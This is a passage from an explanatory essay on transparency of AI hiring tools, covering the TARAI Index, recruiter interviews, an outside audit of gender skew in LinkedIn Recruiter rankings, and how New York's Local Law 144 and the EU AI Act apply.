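Relying on websites caused at least one serious mistake. A recruitment manager at a workshop was confused to see ADP, a large HR product, listed as having no AI, since the manager regularly used its AI to write job descriptions, reply to applicants and filter them. The researchers checked again and found that they had mistaken ADP's own service for ranking candidates for another company's add-on.

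They found the error because somebody in the workshop happened to use the product. Eight people can't check 113 products that way, and vendors can change their websites at any time. In *The Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index*, a short public report, Simpson and Sloane (2025) write that recruiters can use the database to spot where marketing promises may not align with practice. The ADP case suggests that recruiters would also need some experience of the product.

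Other faults can be found only by testing the software. For *Humanless Resources* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. A vendor could describe a product with this fault well enough to earn a "clear" rating.

The rating also influenced users in a way the researchers had not intended. An HR director who needed to recommend three products said he would go through those marked "clear" and perhaps download a demo. Another said she would probably narrow the list to the top three or five. Simpson and colleagues worried that buyers who used the rating this way would overlook useful products. A single rating covers the whole product, so a vendor that explains most of its AI well and one part badly gets only "somewhat clear".

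I think the most revealing result of the walkthroughs is that busy people treated a rating of explanations as a rating of products. The team had already added its reasons for each rating after an earlier workshop, but acknowledged that these help only people who read them. One participant suggested that vendors could use the ratings to improve their marketing. That could make their websites more informative, but vendors might also learn to write just enough to be rated "clear".

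### From one ranking to many products

The TARAI Index applies the idea of contextual transparency by comparing what vendors say about their products, whereas the 2023 label would explain one ranking to the recruiter using it. A recruiter who found someone from Hoboken at the top of the list could look up the product in the index and perhaps learn that it ranks people with AI, but not why that person came first.

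The index most resembles the label's passive factors, which also stay the same from one search to the next. Under the 2023 proposal, however, engineers would establish how a system works, while the index relies largely on marketing copy. The index allows comparison between products, which Stoyanovich and Howe had wanted from nutritional labels and which a label inside LinkedIn Recruiter could not offer. It is also more practical for outsiders to build, since anyone can read a vendor's website.

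The index is also most useful to the person buying a tool, who may not be the recruiter who uses it. The buyer could use it to ask the vendor better questions before the purchase. One participant, who led early-careers recruitment, complained that companies often buy tools without involving the recruiting team, which then discovers that a function it needs costs extra. A recruiter who has to work with a tool the employer has already bought would still need something like the label.

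Simpson and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on 5 November 2025. Sloane's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), dated October, lists it as submitted to CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. In February 2026 the preprint was still in its first version and its record gave no journal reference. No published, submitted or planned paper in the CV has a title that suggests a trial of the 2023 label. The workshops did not test the label either, because participants reviewed a database of products and never worked with a labelled list of candidates.

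## How others received, used and challenged the idea, 2023 to 2026

The label paper attracted little public attention. HR Dive ran a short item on it in March 2023 and could not immediately reach LinkedIn for comment. Academic interest was also modest, with 12 citations listed in a March 2026 record from Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Sloane's own group made the fullest use of the idea, in the TARAI Index.

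Other researchers have worked on the same problems without drawing on the paper. Behzad and colleagues, who audited LinkedIn's rankings, do not cite it, and neither do Brännström and colleagues, who studied municipal hiring. Their findings therefore don't show the paper's influence, but they do test some of its assumptions.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Contextual transparency starts by asking professionals how they work and what they need to know. This is harder if they don't notice where software influences them. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people in the United States who had used generative AI in hiring. The interviewees overwhelmingly said that they alone controlled their hiring decisions (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026).

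Their descriptions of the work made this less clear. One recruitment director said his company did not use AI to make "real decisions in hiring". But his team had Gemini, Google's AI model, transcribe conversations with hiring managers, pick out themes and write the interview questions and scoring rubrics, which needed little further work. Another recruiter advanced candidates approved by an AI agent to interviews "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did what she told it. A third gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

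Suppose a hiring manager describes the data engineer job, and the model produces a rubric that gives a fifth of the marks to "stakeholder communication", which the manager mentioned only in passing. The interviewers then use the rubric to score every candidate. If a designer asked the recruiter what they needed to know about the company's AI, the recruiter would probably talk about rankings and might not think to ask where the rubric came from.

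The recruiters in the 2023 study typically double-checked LinkedIn's results, whereas one recruiter who spoke to Surati and colleagues saw no need to double-check the candidates her screening tool had filtered out. The two studies covered different tools, and the later one included only people who already used generative AI, so this difference doesn't show that recruiters have become less careful. Surati and colleagues also didn't measure whether AI-written rubrics changed who got the job. A recruiter who reads such a rubric, agrees with it and uses it has arguably still made a decision.

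A defender of the 2023 method could reply that Surati and colleagues found the problem by interviewing people. They asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, so they could compare what people did with how much control they felt they had. Designers could do the same and base a label on the steps recruiters describe rather than on what they ask for. The engineering principle would also help because it requires designers to trace how the system works whether or not a recruiter has asked. In the invented case, designers might label the rubric itself to show which criteria came from the manager and which the model added.

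That seems right, but it makes the project much larger. Recruiters might read one label on a ranked list but ignore labels if they appeared on every job description, rubric and summary. The designers would also have to repeat their interviews, because what recruiters make of a fact can change. Some of the interviewees had come to distrust CVs that matched a job description too closely, because they suspected the applicant had used AI. One regarded bold text in a CV as a "yellow flag". A label showing that an applicant matched every keyword could now count against them.

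### What candidates can find out

A label inside LinkedIn Recruiter would also not directly help the candidates it lists. Brännström and colleagues offer an alternative that asks what people in each role in the hiring process need to know to exercise their rights or fulfil their duties. For example, candidates may contest an unfair decision, so they need to know the criteria and how these affected their result. Someone who assesses appeals has to reconstruct the decision, so they need to know whether the municipality followed its own procedure.

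The researchers then map the process as a network of pieces of information and the steps that turn one into another. They consider the process transparent to a role if people in that role can answer all their questions about its design from what they know of the design, and all their questions about particular cases from the case records they can see.

In the municipality's tool, a candidate's score could come from fixed rules, either of two AI scoring methods or an outsourced human scorer. Someone who knew the design would still need a record to tell a particular candidate which of the four had produced their score. The supplier did not disclose this, which mattered because the human scorers took earlier answers into account while the AI scored each answer separately, so the same score could mean different things.

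Brännström and colleagues examined what candidates could learn before the municipality introduced the tool and under three possible ways of using it. In every case, candidates could find out whether they had got the job and at what stage they had dropped out. They could only partly learn the criteria, even before AI was involved. They had to rely on somebody else to learn how the criteria had affected their result. That person could explain this fully while staff scored the applications, but only partly once the tool's scores replaced the staff's.

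Sloane and colleagues could fairly reply that their approach was never only for recruiters, and that a designer could study candidates and make a separate label for them. The municipal case also gives some support to a recruiter's label, because a candidate's question often has to go through a member of staff, who can explain a low score only if they understand it. This helps people who apply for a job, but a person ranked four-hundredth in a LinkedIn search usually doesn't know that a recruiter has run it, so they have no reason to ask.

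Starting from rights and duties avoids relying on what people think to ask, which is an advantage given the interviews about generative AI. But somebody still has to decide which questions count. The researchers spent more than ten hours interviewing the municipality's staff and the tool's supplier, and list no candidates among the interviewees. They also deliberately leave aside whether people would understand the answers. The 2023 proposal is stronger here, since its main purpose is to make information usable for a particular reader. The two methods would work well together. Designers could use rights and duties to draw up the list of questions, then use interviews to find out what is missing and how to phrase the answers.

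### Auditing LinkedIn from outside

Most of the facts needed for the label belong to LinkedIn. The audit by Behzad and colleagues is a good test of how much outsiders can learn without the company's help. They used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month after a free trial, without LinkedIn's permission.

They searched for 40 occupations in the New York area, repeating each search on five consecutive days and collecting up to 200 results each time. To imitate a recruiter's more specific searches, they also had an OpenAI model turn real job adverts into Boolean queries. They narrowed each query until it returned fewer than 1,000 people, so they could collect the whole list.

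When the researchers labelled 5,700 profiles by hand, their labels matched 95% of the genders they had inferred from first names. For race, also inferred from names, agreement was only 65.5% with four categories and 72% with two, so the results on gender deserve more weight.

To measure imbalance, they used a formula from LinkedIn's own research:

skew = ln(group's share of the first *k* places ÷ group's share of all candidates retrieved).

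A skew of zero means the two shares are equal. If women are 40% of the candidates retrieved but 8 of the first 25 (32%), the skew is ln(0.32 ÷ 0.40), or about −0.22.

LinkedIn reported in 2019 that adjusting its rankings by gender had improved the average skew of the worst-represented group in the first 100 places from −0.259 to −0.011. This means the group rose from about 77% to about 99% of its expected share. Behzad and colleagues compared the −0.011 figure with the results of 12 searches for which they had almost complete lists. The skew was significantly worse at the end of each of the first four pages, and women were the under-represented group.

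The gap was widest at the very top. Rounding accounts for some of it, as women cannot be exactly 40% of the first three people, but a gap remained after the researchers corrected for this. Over the five days, women also dropped out of the first 25 or 50 places more often than men, by about seven percentage points.

The audit could not establish why. The imbalance had mostly disappeared by the third or fourth page, from which the researchers infer that LinkedIn probably still makes some demographic adjustment. This is weak evidence, because the proportions in any list approach the overall figure as one counts further down. The researchers also could not tell whether a person had left the top of the list because of a new job or because the ranker had moved them. Test profiles that differed in one attribute would have helped, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks prevented the researchers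 from creating them. The audit's 12 searches, made from a restricted account, are also a small sample of what recruiters do on LinkedIn.

So outsiders can find a pattern across many searches, but they can't explain why a particular candidate came sixth. They could use the passive part of a label to tell recruiters that women tend to be under-represented on the first page and advise them to read on to the fourth. An independent tool could also produce some of the active part by counting how many of the visible profiles mention Python. But only LinkedIn could explain why six people who don't mention Python were in the top 20 in the invented search.

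Behzad and colleagues want LinkedIn to publish technical documentation of its ranking methods and adjustments, and to let auditors create test accounts that real recruiters would not see. LinkedIn could do both voluntarily, but a legal duty would be more dependable.

### New York City and the European Union

The claim that contextual transparency could help meet legal requirements is much stronger for the European Union than for New York City.

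New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have a bias audit before they use an automated tool for employment decisions. The law took effect on 1 January 2023. The city postponed enforcement until April after receiving many queries, as HR Dive reported, and began enforcing the law that July. For each sex, race and ethnicity category, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what characteristics the tool will assess.

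None of this information is for recruiters, and a yearly ratio would not help them understand a search. The law also concerns job applicants, so it does not cover a search for LinkedIn members who haven't applied.

The city's rules narrow the law further. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer could therefore fall outside the law if its recruiters double-check a ranking, or if it sincerely believes its AI makes no real decisions.

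Enforcement has also been ineffective, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The EU's AI Act covers more of the hiring process. It classes AI for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons" as high-risk and divides responsibility between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, here the employer. The provider must give the employer instructions and design the system so that people can interpret its output and oversee it. The employer must tell applicants that the system plays a part in the decision. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

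The split between provider and deployer is not always clear. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, point out that buyers may adapt a system after delivery and that its documentation may not reflect how they use it. A vendor's description on a label could therefore be accurate when written but wrong for a particular employer.

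Most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU postponed the main deadline for high-risk uses such as recruitment by 16 months. The EU did not postpone Article 50, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI. A candidate interviewed by a chatbot should therefore already know it is a chatbot, but the rule does not help a recruiter reading a ranked list.

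| Rule | Who must learn what | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Applicants: that the employer will use a tool, and what it assesses. The public: a summary of the bias audit. | Enforced since July 2023 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People dealing with an AI system: that it is AI. | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, main high-risk duties | Employers: how to interpret and oversee the system. Applicants: that it plays a part in the decision. | From 2 December 2027 |

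The European Parliament adopted the changes in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that they are more cosmetic than real, and that the EU gained time without fixing a law that demands too much of high-risk systems. Vendors of recruiting software have more than an extra year to prepare, but they still have to work out what counts as an output that a recruiter can interpret.

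### Showing that recruiters understand

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* attempts to make these duties concrete. Academic researchers worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to break the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for developers of recruitment systems.

Some of these questions are close to those behind the 2023 label. One is what information and tools a developer provides to help people interpret the output. Its explanation is specifically about recruiters, who should understand a candidate's score well enough to detect errors and overrule the system. Another is a request for tests or usability studies showing that overseers can spot anomalies and step in. It also covers what the developer has done to prevent over-reliance on the system, with A/B results as possible evidence that these measures work.

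A vendor that had interviewed recruiters, built a label around their work and tested it would have good answers to all of these questions. A vendor that had only added a chart of the most influential inputs could answer the question about tools, but would have no evidence that recruiters read the chart correctly. Tailoring could help most with compliance here, although the questions are the researchers' interpretation of the Act, and a vendor might satisfy a regulator in other ways, such as by training recruiters. The researchers have not yet evaluated the questions in user studies.

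Vendors cannot tailor information they don't have. Many now build on general-purpose models from other companies. The Act requires the developers of these models to give vendors only high-level documentation, while regulators can obtain a fuller technical account. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* therefore recommends written agreements under which model developers would share more. Without such an agreement, a vendor might be unable to tell recruiters what they want to know about a candidate's score, even if it understood their needs.
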